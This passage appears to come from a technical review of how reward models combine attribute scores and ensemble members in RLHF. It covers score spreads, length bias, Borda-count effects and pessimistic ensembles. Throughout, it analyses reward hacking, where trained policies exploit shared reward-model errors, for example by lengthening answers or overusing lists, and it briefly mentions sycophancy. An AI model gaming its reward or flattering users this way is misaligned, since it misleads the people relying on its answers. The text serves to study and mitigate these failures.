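Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, collected new ratings for answers from stronger models and combined three of the heads with fixed weights. They chose the weights that best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench, a test set for reward models.

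| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal weight | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Share of the nominal weights | 34% | 42% | 24% |
| Standard deviation of the human ratings | 1.27 | 1.27 | 0.65 |
| Weight × standard deviation | 0.83 | 1.02 | 0.29 |

Coherence has 24% of the nominal weight, but its effective weight is only between 7% and 11%. This range covers every possible correlation between correctness and coherence, which must lie between 0.18 and 0.76 because helpfulness has a correlation of 0.94 with correctness and 0.50 with coherence. The calculation uses human ratings from the whole dataset, and the reward model's scores for answers to a single prompt could give a different figure.

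Coherence varies so little because its scores are close to the maximum of 4. Its average rose from 3.30 in HelpSteer to 3.64 in HelpSteer2, and its standard deviation fell from 0.77 to 0.65.

Fixed weights also can't adjust to the prompt, even though safety matters more for a question about explosives than for one about algebra. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter model with 19 heads and a gate. The gate is a small network that reads the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights that add up to one. Because the gate doesn't see the answer, all answers to a prompt get the same weights, and the formulas for a weighted sum apply within each prompt.

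ArmoRM's training data came from eight datasets with different rating scales, which the researchers converted to a range of 0 to 1. Ratings on the same range can still have different spreads. A yes-or-no safety label has a standard deviation of 0.5 if half of the answers are safe, while the converted HelpSteer coherence ratings have a standard deviation of 0.19.

The gate can compensate for these differences in spread, because the researchers trained it to predict which of two answers people prefer overall. But this makes its weights hard to interpret, since a head with a small spread needs a large weight to have much effect, and a large weight therefore doesn't show that an attribute is important. ArmoRM was partly meant to let people see how much of a score comes from, say, helpfulness and how much from length. To see this, they would need to multiply each weight by the spread of its head.

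ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for a conventional reward model of the same size. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the gate, because ArmoRM also had more heads, other training data and a correction for length.

Later models have mostly combined the scores in simpler ways. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model, DRM, on ArmoRM's 19 attributes and took the unweighted average of the scores, so each attribute's influence depends on its spread and its correlations with the others. DRM still matched or surpassed ArmoRM on standard tests.

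*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes SMORM, a reward model with one head for overall preference and others for individual attributes. One version averages both kinds of score, although nothing in the training puts them on the same scale. It performed about as well as a version that used only the overall head. The researchers explain this with a theorem that a high overall score guarantees a reasonably high average attribute score. A simpler possibility is that the overall score varied much more than the attribute scores and so dominated the average. Comparing the spreads of the two kinds of score would help to settle this.

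### Why the scale doesn't measure importance

Developers can also train a head on comparisons, by asking people which of two answers is better on some attribute. The usual loss function comes from the model of preferences described earlier, known as the Bradley–Terry model. A rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(d), where d is A's score minus B's. If a share p of raters prefer A, the average loss is

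−p·log σ(d) − (1 − p)·log(1 − σ(d))

Its derivative with respect to d is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest when σ(d) = p, which gives

d = log(p / (1 − p))

If 95% of raters prefer A to B, the gap between the two scores is log 19, or about 2.9. If 60% do, it is log 1.5, or about 0.4. With an even split, the gap is zero. If the raters are unanimous, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the gap depends on when training stops and on whatever else limits the scores.

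In practice, most pairs have only one label, so the model learns from similar pairs. The reward gap then reflects how consistently raters judge pairs of that kind.

Suppose a designer wants answers to be tidy and tactful. Raters agree 95% of the time on which answer is tidier, but only 60% of the time on which is more tactful. Half of the model's answers are tidy and, independently, half are tactful. The standard deviation of each reward is half the gap between its two values, so it is 1.47 for tidiness and 0.20 for tact. With equal nominal weights, tidiness has an effective weight of 98%. An untidy but tactful answer scores lower than a tidy but tactless one, although nobody has said that tidiness matters more. The designer would have to give tact 88% of the nominal weight for the two to have equal influence.

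How developers process the labels also changes the scale. The table shows the gap they would get using single labels, the majority vote of three raters, or only the pairs on which all three raters agree.

| Share of raters who prefer A | Single labels | Majority of three | Unanimous pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.15 | 4.16 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 4.92 | 8.83 |

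Keeping only unanimous pairs cubes the odds, which triples every reward gap. If developers did this for one attribute and used single labels for another, the filtered attribute's influence would triple.

Real datasets use similar filters. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) removed 10% of their pairs because the raters disagreed too much, and another 22% because the average preference rounded to zero. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, rose from 0.49 to 0.88. The filters remove noise, but they also make the raters look more unanimous than they were.

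Published agreement figures are also easy to misread, because many of them measure how often two raters agree with each other. If 75% of raters prefer A, two randomly chosen raters agree only about 63% of the time. The reward gap is then 1.1, but someone who mistook the 63% for the share preferring A would calculate 0.5.

Raters may disagree because they are careless, because the answers are almost equally good, or because they want different things. The loss function treats all three cases alike. A small reward gap is reasonable in the first two, but in the third it can hide strong preferences on both sides.

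One remedy is to ask raters how strong their preference is. Wang and colleagues multiplied each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3. If 60% of similar pairs favoured A slightly (1) and 40% favoured B strongly (3), the weighted odds of A to B would be 0.6 to 1.2, and B would get the higher score. The model trained with this loss scored 92.7 on RewardBench, compared with 91.5 for the ordinary loss. RewardBench only counts how often a model ranks two answers correctly, so the result doesn't show whether the size of the gaps between scores became more meaningful.

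Disagreement has a different effect on heads trained on ratings, as in HelpSteer2 and ArmoRM, where it makes the scores less spread out than the individual ratings. A model that minimises squared error learns the average rating an answer would get, so its scores leave out chance differences between raters. In HelpSteer2, the final agreement between raters was 0.79 for helpfulness and 0.43 for coherence. If we read these numbers as the share of variance that depends on the answer itself, a perfect model's scores would have 89% of the spread of individual ratings for helpfulness and 65% for coherence. Breeders shrink their estimates for hard-to-measure traits in the same way. Shrinking is useful when the disagreement is noise, but the resulting spread still doesn't measure how important each attribute is.

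The link between agreement and score gaps follows mathematically from the loss, but we can only infer that trained attribute heads follow it closely. The closest measurements are in *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), which compared scores for preferred and rejected answers in several categories of RewardBench. For Skywork-Reward, which gives a single score, the average gap was 9.4 for safety, 6.4 for helpfulness, 5.2 for verbosity and 4.5 for correctness. For ArmoRM, it was 0.10 for safety and 0.02 for correctness.

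Safety may have the largest gaps because it is easy to judge whether an answer refuses a dangerous request. But safety here is a category of test pairs, not an attribute, so the gaps may be larger because the answers in those pairs differ more. Rater agreement can't fully explain the gaps, because under the Bradley–Terry model a gap of 9.4 means that more than 99.99% of raters agree, which is implausible for human judgements. Filtered labels or long training on one-sided pairs could produce gaps that large.

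Some developers already treat the scales as incomparable. In *Beyond Single*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a separate Bradley–Terry model for each attribute. They divided each model's score gaps by a chosen quantile of their absolute values, clipped the results to between −1 and 1, and added them up. They then used the sums to select training data on which the attributes agreed. Training on the selected data worked better than training on overall preferences, but the comparison tested the whole method, not the rescaling alone.

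### How length enters through many heads

Raters often prefer longer answers, so many heads learn to reward length along with the attribute they are supposed to measure. When developers add up the heads' scores, the parts specific to each head partly average out, but the shared reward for length doesn't.

Suppose K heads have equal spreads and weights, each has a correlation of ρ with length, and they have nothing else in common. The correlation between their sum and length is then

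ρ·√K / √(1 + (K − 1)·ρ²)

If ρ is 0.4, the correlation is 0.66 for four heads and 0.89 for nineteen. Best-of-16 would increase length by about 1.6 standard deviations with nineteen heads and 0.7 with one, even though no head is meant to measure length.

Real heads also tend to give good answers higher scores, which makes the effect smaller. If the parts of their scores unrelated to length have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the sum of nineteen heads has a correlation of 0.52 with length instead of 0.89. Nadaf found signs of such overlap in ArmoRM. The internal directions for four kinds of quality all pointed partly the same way, with cosine similarities between 0.34 and 0.95 (1 would mean identical directions).

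The ArmoRM researchers found that most of their 19 scores were highly correlated with verbosity. Since the gate can't use negative weights, it couldn't subtract the verbosity score to cancel this out. They therefore corrected every head before applying the gate:

corrected r_i = r_i − λ_i·r_verbosity

They chose each λ_i so that the corrected score had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset, UltraFeedback. With the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, this gives

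λ_i = Cov(r_i, r_verbosity) / Var(r_verbosity)

In HelpSteer's human ratings, for example, helpfulness and verbosity have a correlation of 0.26 and similar standard deviations, so λ is 0.27. The correction therefore subtracts 0.27 points from the helpfulness score for each additional point of verbosity. This removes less than 7% of the variance in helpfulness, so it has little effect on one head, but it can matter a lot when many heads share the same bias.

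If every corrected head has zero covariance with verbosity, so does any sum of them with fixed weights. ArmoRM's total doesn't have this guarantee, because the gate changes the weights from prompt to prompt and the correction uses Spearman correlation, which compares ranks. Zero rank correlation for each head doesn't guarantee zero for their sum. A correlation that is zero across a whole dataset can also be positive for some prompts and negative for others, and it may stop being zero once training changes the answers. If some longer answers really are more complete, the correction penalises them for that as well.

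There is little direct evidence on how well the correction works. In Nadaf's test of length bias, ArmoRM showed almost no preference for longer or shorter answers, but the test had only three pairs.

Removing length also leaves other shared biases in place. In the SMORM experiments, Zhang and colleagues tested ODIN, which trains separate scores for quality and length. They used a larger reward model in place of human judgement. Training on ODIN's quality score lowered the responses' scores from the larger model, although best-of-n with ODIN raised them slightly. They conclude that correcting for length alone isn't enough to prevent reward hacking.

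### When one score has to represent everyone

Many developers ask raters only which answer is better overall, not how it scores on separate attributes. NVIDIA's later dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), contains overall preferences for more than 40,000 pairs from over 6,400 people. The designer no longer sets nominal weights, but raters still have to weigh the attributes against each other, and the guidelines influence how they do it. For example, raters comparing code were told to consider whether the program had enough comments and followed established style.

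Preferences on different attributes often conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that in nearly 30% of UltraFeedback samples, the preference on at least one attribute conflicted with the overall preference. A reward model trained on overall preferences learns some compromise between the attributes, and if raters make different compromises, it has to combine those too.

Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model can't see, such as the rater's own needs. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of their result in the DRM paper, Bradley–Terry training on such data implicitly applies the Borda count, a voting rule that can disagree with average utility.

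The Borda count of an answer is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, added up over all the other answers. We can see why it appears by assuming that raters compare every pair equally often and that the model can give each answer any score. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero for answer i gives

sum over j of σ(r_i − r_j) = sum over j of p_ij

where p_ij is the share of raters who prefer i to j. The right-hand side is the Borda count. The left-hand side increases with r_i, so answers with higher Borda counts get higher scores.

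This makes the ranking depend on which other answers are in the data. Suppose answer A has no explanations, B has short ones and C has long ones. Experts, who make up 60% of the raters, prefer A to B and B to C. Beginners, the other 40%, prefer B to C and C to A.

| | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
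| Answer B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| Answer C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

With only A and B in the data, the reward model would score A higher, because 60% of raters prefer it. Adding C gives B the highest score, although the raters' preferences haven't changed. The implicit weight of explanations therefore depends on which answers developers choose to compare, as well as on what people want.

Pooling also loses information about how strongly people feel. Suppose 70% of raters prefer an answer by a gap of 2 on the Bradley–Terry scale and 30% prefer the alternative by a gap of 6. The average utility favours the alternative by 0.4, but the first answer wins about 62% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it 0.5 higher. This happens because a rater with a gap of 2 already chooses their favourite 88% of the time, and a gap of 6 raises this only to nearly 100%.

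More disagreement between people makes the learned gap smaller, even when the average preference stays the same. In the next table, people prefer answers with some property by an average gap of 1. Half of them have a gap above that average, and the other half have a gap below it by the same amount.

| Individual gaps | Standard deviation between people | Share of choices for the property | Learned gap |
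|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone 1 | 0 | 73% | 1.00 |
| Half 2, half 0 | 1 | 69% | 0.80 |
| Half 4, half −2 | 3 | 55% | 0.20 |

For small differences between people, the share of choices is approximately

σ(average gap) + ½·σ″(average gap)·(variance of the gaps between people)

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. It is negative when the average gap is positive, so disagreement pulls the share towards one half. If one property is in the first row of the table and another in the last, the reward model gives the first five times the gap, although people value both equally on average.

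*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) cites a paper by Shirali and colleagues (2025) as showing that pooled training differs from using the average of individual choice probabilities by a variance term that depends on how dispersed preferences are. Like the Borda result, this is a mathematical finding about idealised training, and neither measures the size of the distortion in a particular commercial reward model.

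Wojtowicz and colleagues calculate how individual people are affected when a model follows its learned preferences more strictly. People gain if their preferences tend to agree with the model's across decisions, and lose if their preferences tend to conflict with the model's. If we treat each person's utility as a reward dimension, the social total is a weighted sum of rewards, and this result resembles the covariance rule for selection, under which a dimension falls if its covariance with the total is negative. Their formula assumes that everyone's utility is a linear function of the same features.

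The small gaps that disagreement produces can also weaken methods such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) prove that a prompt's DPO update can't exceed a constant times the cube root of the prompt's preference variance, which measures how much the predicted preference probabilities vary between pairs of answers. If agreement falls from 95% to 60% and nothing else changes, this variance becomes about 20 times smaller and the limit falls by a factor of 2.7.

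Guo and colleagues recommend training on the prompts with the highest preference variance. On UltraFeedback, training on the top 10% gave better results than training on the full dataset. Selecting prompts this way might also remove many of those on which people disagree, though the experiments didn't measure its effect on individual attributes.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. A property that nobody cares about then gets a narrow range around zero, while one that some people love and others hate gets a wide range. A single score could be near zero in both cases. (This range describes uncertainty about one answer. It is different from a reward's spread, which compares different answers.)

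One of their two variants uses a normal distribution, which has only one peak and so can't represent two camps. The other gives a probability to each of a fixed set of score levels, so it can have several peaks. DRM can too, without fixing the levels in advance. When Wang and colleagues compared its predictions with repeated human ratings, answers that caused more disagreement tended to get distributions with more distinct peaks. Developers still have to decide how to turn the distribution into one score. Averaging discards the disagreement, while cautiously using the lower end of the range penalises answers that divide people, even if most people like them.

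## What happens when several reward models are averaged?

A reward model gives some poor answers high scores by mistake, and best-of-n or reinforcement learning tends to find them. A common defence is an ensemble, a group of reward models trained for the same purpose whose scores developers combine into one. If the models make different mistakes, an answer that one of them overrates will usually get ordinary scores from the others. Averaging the scores then reduces the error, and taking the lowest score excludes the inflated one.

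*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect averaging to help. If a learned reward is close to the true reward on the answers that the untrained model writes, the gain from training on the learned reward carries over to the true reward. Averaging several reward models is one way to bring the learned reward closer to the true one.

An average is a weighted sum with equal nominal weights, so each model's effective weight depends on the spread of its scores. There is rarely a reason to want one model in an ensemble to dominate, because they are all supposed to measure the same thing. This differs from combining rewards for correctness and brevity, where a designer may want correctness to count more.

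### Spread and disagreement

"Variance" can mean two things here. The variance of one model's scores across answers determines that model's influence on the average. The variance of different models' scores for the same answer measures how much the models disagree, and researchers treat this disagreement as a warning that the score may be unreliable.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways to combine the scores R_1 to R_k that k models give to an answer:

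- Mean: (R_1 + ... + R_k) / k
- Worst case: min(R_1, ..., R_k)
- Variance-penalised: mean − λ·(variance of R_1, ..., R_k)

The variance in the last rule measures how much the reward models disagree, and λ sets the weight given to that disagreement. The table below applies the rules to an invented example with λ = 0.5.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
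| Answer A | 2 | −7 | 10 | 1.7 | **−7** | −22.4 |
| Answer B | 3 | −8 | 20 | 5.0 | −8 | −61.3 |
| Answer C | 1 | −9 | 30 | **7.3** | −9 | −129.4 |
| Answer D | 0 | −10 | 0 | −3.3 | −10 | **−14.4** |

Each rule picks a different answer, and none picks B, the only answer that every model ranks first or second. The mean ranks the answers in the same order as Model 3, because Model 3 has ten times the spread of the others and an effective weight of 92%. The worst-case rule ranks them in the same order as Model 2, because Model 2's scores are so low that they are always the minimum. This offset doesn't affect the mean's choice. The variance-penalised rule picks D, which all three models rank last, because D's raw scores are closest together.

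Now suppose we standardise each model's scores over the four answers.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.45 | 1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.18 |
| Answer B | 1.34 | 0.45 | 0.45 | **0.75** | **0.45** | **0.66** |
| Answer C | −0.45 | −0.45 | 1.34 | 0.15 | −0.45 | −0.21 |
| Answer D | −1.34 | −1.34 | −1.34 | −1.34 | −1.34 | −1.34 |

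All three rules now pick B, and the disagreement about D is zero. The worst-case rule would also have picked B if each model's average had been subtracted without dividing by its standard deviation. But without that division, a model with a large spread, such as Model 3, sets the minimum for almost every answer it rates below average and has little effect on the rest.

Developers who combine different reward models often standardise their scores first. *CSPF* (2026) uses each model's mean and standard deviation on the training data, while *DARC* (2026) calculates them separately for each prompt. Using the same constants for every prompt can leave an offset that changes from prompt to prompt, which matters when taking the minimum of the models' scores. Standardising within each prompt removes this offset, but it also enlarges differences that may be too small to mean anything, as GDPO did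 with the length rewards.

The variance penalty also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so with the same λ, the penalty doubles relative to the mean. Subtracting the standard deviation instead of the variance avoids this problem.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are special cases or approximations of one formula:

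combined score = −β·log(average of exp(−R_i/β))

A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the worst case. If the scores for an answer are normally distributed, the formula becomes the variance penalty, which is the mean minus λ times the variance, with λ = 1/(2β). With other distributions, the penalty can push the result below every model's score, which no weighting of the models could produce. In the first table, answer A's penalised score is −22.4, although no model gives it less than −7. The exact formula gives −5.9. Hahami and colleagues also point out that a variance estimated from five models has a typical error of about 71%.

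### Experiments with five reward models

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters instead of human judgement to label pairs of answers. In some runs they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters. They then trained five much smaller reward models on the same pairs. The five models differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data.

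With reward models of 44 million parameters and n as high as 12,500, best-of-n ended with a true reward about 30% higher with an ensemble than with a single model. With noisy labels, the improvement was up to about 75%, but averaging eventually led to overoptimisation, where the true reward fell as n increased. The two conservative rules avoided this.

The choice of rule mattered less than these curves suggest. In direct comparisons with noisy labels, answers chosen by the mean beat those chosen by single models 57.8% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the worst case and 58.2% for the variance penalty. The differences were larger with PPO, an older policy-gradient method. With the smallest reward models, the mean won 50.8% of comparisons, while the worst case won 57.9% and the variance penalty 59.0%.

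Disagreement between the five reward models may explain why. During PPO with noisy labels, the variance between their scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy was trained on their mean, but only about 20% when the variance was penalized. Training on the mean seems to have moved the policy towards answers that some of the models overrated.

The paper doesn't describe standardising the five models. Their spreads were probably similar, since they had the same size, data and training settings. Their offsets could have differed more, because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. But the worst case performed well, so the offsets can't have done much harm.

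Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, dealt with the offsets by adding a small penalty, during training on preference pairs, on the squared sum of each pair's scores. This pulls the scores towards an average of zero. They explain that the median and the minimum would be meaningless without such a correction. The penalty doesn't equalise the spreads, however, and the paper doesn't report dividing the scores by their spreads before combining them.

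They also made the members more diverse. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare five reward models built on the same pretrained model with five built on different pretrained models. The table shows how often best-of-n with the largest reward models (3 billion parameters) beat the original model's answers.

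| | Summaries of Reddit posts, n = 64 | Helpful dialogue, n = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Same pretrained model, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Different pretrained models, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Different pretrained models, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Different pretrained models, worst case | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Diversity among the reward models helped more than combining their scores cautiously. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so it may have shared some of the ensemble's mistakes. A separate judge, PaLM 2, also rated the ensembles above single models on both tasks, but its ratings showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

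Ensembles of the smallest reward models didn't prevent reward hacking, even as measured by the more favorable judge. On the summaries, weakening the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the judge's score from −0.40 to −1.78 with a single model. With the mean of five models from different pretraining runs, the score still fell from −0.37 to −0.82.

Eisenstein and colleagues identified five patterns that reinforcement learning produced in the outputs despite the ensemble. In the dialogue task, about 8% of answers in the preference data were formatted as lists, compared with roughly 50% after training. The Reddit summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the posts. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. The individual reward models also rewarded these patterns, so combining the models did little to prevent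 them.

### How much is scale and how much is shared error?

Rescaling can't remove an error that all the reward models share. If all five give a response a higher score for using lists, the mean and minimum of their rescaled scores will also be higher.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, measure what such errors cost. They first put the judges on a common scale. If J judges have errors of equal variance with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as the mean of this many independent judges:

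effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)·ρ)

In one test, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.56 between their errors. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because the researchers measured errors against another learned model, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by all four.

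We can make a similar calculation for unequal spreads. Suppose five models have independent errors and would be equally accurate if standardised. With spreads s_1 to s_5, their unstandardised mean is worth

(s_1 + ... + s_5)² / (s_1² + ... + s_5²)

independent models on a common scale. If the spreads are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the result is 4.9, so almost nothing is lost. If one model has ten times the spread of the others, it drops to 1.9. Equal spreads with an error correlation of 0.56 give about 1.6.

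So scale probably explains little of what Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. found, because the members of each ensemble were trained in nearly identical ways. Averaging helped mainly by reducing the effect of the members' separate mistakes, and the remaining failures came mainly from mistakes they shared. Scale matters more when a developer averages unrelated reward models. For example, an unstandardised mean of Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM would be determined almost entirely by Skywork-Reward, because its score gaps are much larger. None of these experiments compared the same ensemble with and without rescaling, so this explanation is based on calculation.

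Disagreement doesn't reveal shared errors either. Afrin and Shihab split each judge's error into a part that all the judges share and an independent part of its own:

variance of the mean's error = shared variance + own variance / J

average disagreement = own variance·(J − 1) / J

The shared variance is missing from the second formula, so a variance penalty can't act on it. The paper also proves that no other calculation on the judges' scores alone can detect shared errors. If an answer were better than we thought and every judge underrated it by the same amount, the scores would be the same as they are now. Finding such errors requires outside evidence, such as a program that checks whether an answer is correct.

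Afrin and Shihab used five calibrated reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K math problems. The answers came from a very small language model, and only about 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. Choosing by the mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 10.8% for both the worst case and the variance penalty, and 7.5% for the best single model. No rule reliably beat the mean. Five models beat one by 2.8 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 5.8. Even with the rewards on a common scale, the ensemble failed to pick a correct answer for most of the problems that had one.

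### Averaging the weights of the networks

Running five reward models takes about five times as much compute as running one. Weight averaging, which Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2024 as WARM, avoids this by averaging the models' parameters into a single network. That network gives only one score per answer, so developers can no longer measure how much the models disagree. Weight averaging doesn't necessarily solve the scale problem either. If the models differed only in a linear final layer, averaging their parameters would give exactly the mean of their scores, and the model whose scores vary most would still dominate.

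In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared this method with the mean and the worst case. They repeated the process four times, each time collecting new preferences on the latest policy's answers and training a new reward model. The three ways of combining the reward models performed similarly. Training each new reward model on the preferences from all rounds so far made a much bigger difference. This fits the diagnosis of shared error, since new data can correct a mistake that all the existing models make.

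### Pessimism without an ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that ensembles fail because reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way when answers are far from their training data. They suggest measuring that distance directly. Yu and colleagues do something close to this with a single reward model, in a method they call "caution". They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its predictions are worse on unusual answers, so they subtract the prediction error from the reward before choosing the best of n answers.

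On GSM8K, with n = 512, this raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%. Yu and colleagues used a separate set of answers to standardise both the reward and the prediction error, so the penalty's weight sets its size relative to the reward. The table shows a second set of runs in which they varied this weight. The effective weights are calculated on the assumption that reward and prediction error are uncorrelated.

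| Nominal weight of the penalty | Effective weight of the penalty | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 72.5% |
| 0.4 | 31% | 76.0% |
| 0.6 | 69% | 80.2% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 81.0% |
| 1 | 100% | 79.8% |

Accuracy was highest when the reward model had almost no influence. On BigBench-Hard, the penalty alone reached 22.1% at n = 512, against 11.0% for the combination and 1.7% for the reward model alone. Much of the benefit therefore came from choosing typical answers, and on the harder test the reward model made the choices worse. This may not hold for tasks where the best answers are unusual.

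Developers can also build pessimism into the reward model itself. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, fine-tune a reward model to give low scores to the answers that best-of-n would select with it, relative to ordinary answers. The training also includes the usual preference loss, which discourages the model from simply shrinking all its scores, because it penalises score gaps that are too small to explain the human choices. On the Reddit summaries, the win rate of best-of-n against human-written summaries rose from 32.0% to 39.2%. A policy trained on this reward without any KL penalty also produced good summaries.

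Optimizing only for the worst case can also reject good answers. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) therefore combine a worst-case objective with the reward from the most confident ensemble member. The members are heads on a shared network, trained with squared error partly so that they all score on the same range. They report better results than standard training on most of their benchmarks.

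*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) examines reasoning models that first learn from a fixed dataset and then continue with reinforcement learning on their own answers. It finds that keeping a model closer to its starting point in the first stage, which is meant to make the second stage safer, can instead make reward hacking worse when the new answers are unlike the reward models' training data.

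## Can reported side effects of fine-tuning be explained this way?

Fine-tuned models often change in ways nobody asked for, such as giving longer answers or flattering their users. A reward with high variance can cause such changes, but so can a badly chosen weight, an exploitable reward, the training data or the loss function. Few published reports contain the numbers needed to tell these causes apart.

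### What would establish the variance explanation

To show that spread caused a side effect, developers would first have to log every reward for every answer, grouped by prompt. If the side effect is length, they could then calculate

Cov(length, S) = w_1·Cov(length, r_1) + ... + w_K·Cov(length, r_K)

Each term on the right shows how strongly one reward pushes length up or down. The variance explanation holds only if the largest term is large because its reward has a large spread rather than a large nominal weight.

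The developers would then repeat the run with the rewards rescaled to similar spreads. They would have to keep the average update size the same, because smaller updates weaken every side effect. If the side effect disappeared while the main reward still rose, the difference in spread was a cause.

The wrong-language translations described earlier nearly meet this standard, since rescaling prevented them. However, the published spreads were measured across different sentences rather than across translations of the same sentence. None of the cases below fully meets the standard.

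| Side effect | Spreads or covariances within a prompt | Effect of rescaling the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers, one reward model | Correlation of length with reward | Can't change the balance, since there is only one reward |
| Sycophancy in GPT-4o | Not published | Not published |
| Neglected image quality, three rewards | Not published | Quality improved, but other things changed too |
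| Long, less accurate answers, medical checklists | Published only for a different model and different groups of criteria | Not tested directly |

### Longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, the classic study of length growth, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B with PPO on three kinds of preference data: human ratings of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical questions (Stack), and machine-generated preferences between dialogue replies (RLCD).

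| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Longest of 8 answers from the model before PPO | 141 | 249 | 117 |
| Correlation of length and reward, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The last row comes from sorting the answers into bins 20 tokens wide and measuring how much the reward rose within each bin. On WebGPT the reward hardly rose within bins, so almost all of the gain came from longer answers.

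These runs had only one reward model, so its effective weight was 100%. Length had no weight of its own and rose because it correlated with the reward, like the hitchhiking traits described earlier. Rescaling a single reward can't change the balance between length and quality within it. When Singhal and colleagues divided the reward by a running estimate of its standard deviation, answers on WebGPT averaged only 128 tokens, but the reward also rose less, and length still accounted for a similar share of that increase.

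Changing the reward model's training data did more, at least on Stack. The researchers removed preference pairs until the preferred answers were not longer on average than the rejected ones, and the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.55 to −0.09. PPO then shortened the answers to 148 tokens, and a simulated judge preferred them to standard PPO's answers 57% of the time. This is good evidence that the covariance between length and reward had caused the growth on Stack. The method failed on the other datasets. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation fell only to 0.62, and answers still grew.

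Preference training still lengthens answers. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that GRPO doubled the average answer of Qwen3-8B on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that rescales rewards to suppress gains from length alone kept the average at 1,178 while the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8, so the extra length was unnecessary. But the method targets length directly, so this result doesn't show that a difference in variance between rewards caused the growth.

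Part of the growth in answer length may come from the loss function. GRPO averages each answer's loss over its tokens, so each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 100 tokens. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, cites the Dr. GRPO paper's finding that this "artificially increases response length (especially for incorrect outputs)". Changing the spreads of the rewards would not remove this bias.

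The training data can determine whether answers get longer or shorter. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a vision-language model whose answers got longer when it trained on two datasets together and much shorter when it trained on only one of them. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median answers of Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B got shorter during reinforcement learning, perhaps because shorter answers are more likely to finish within the token limit.

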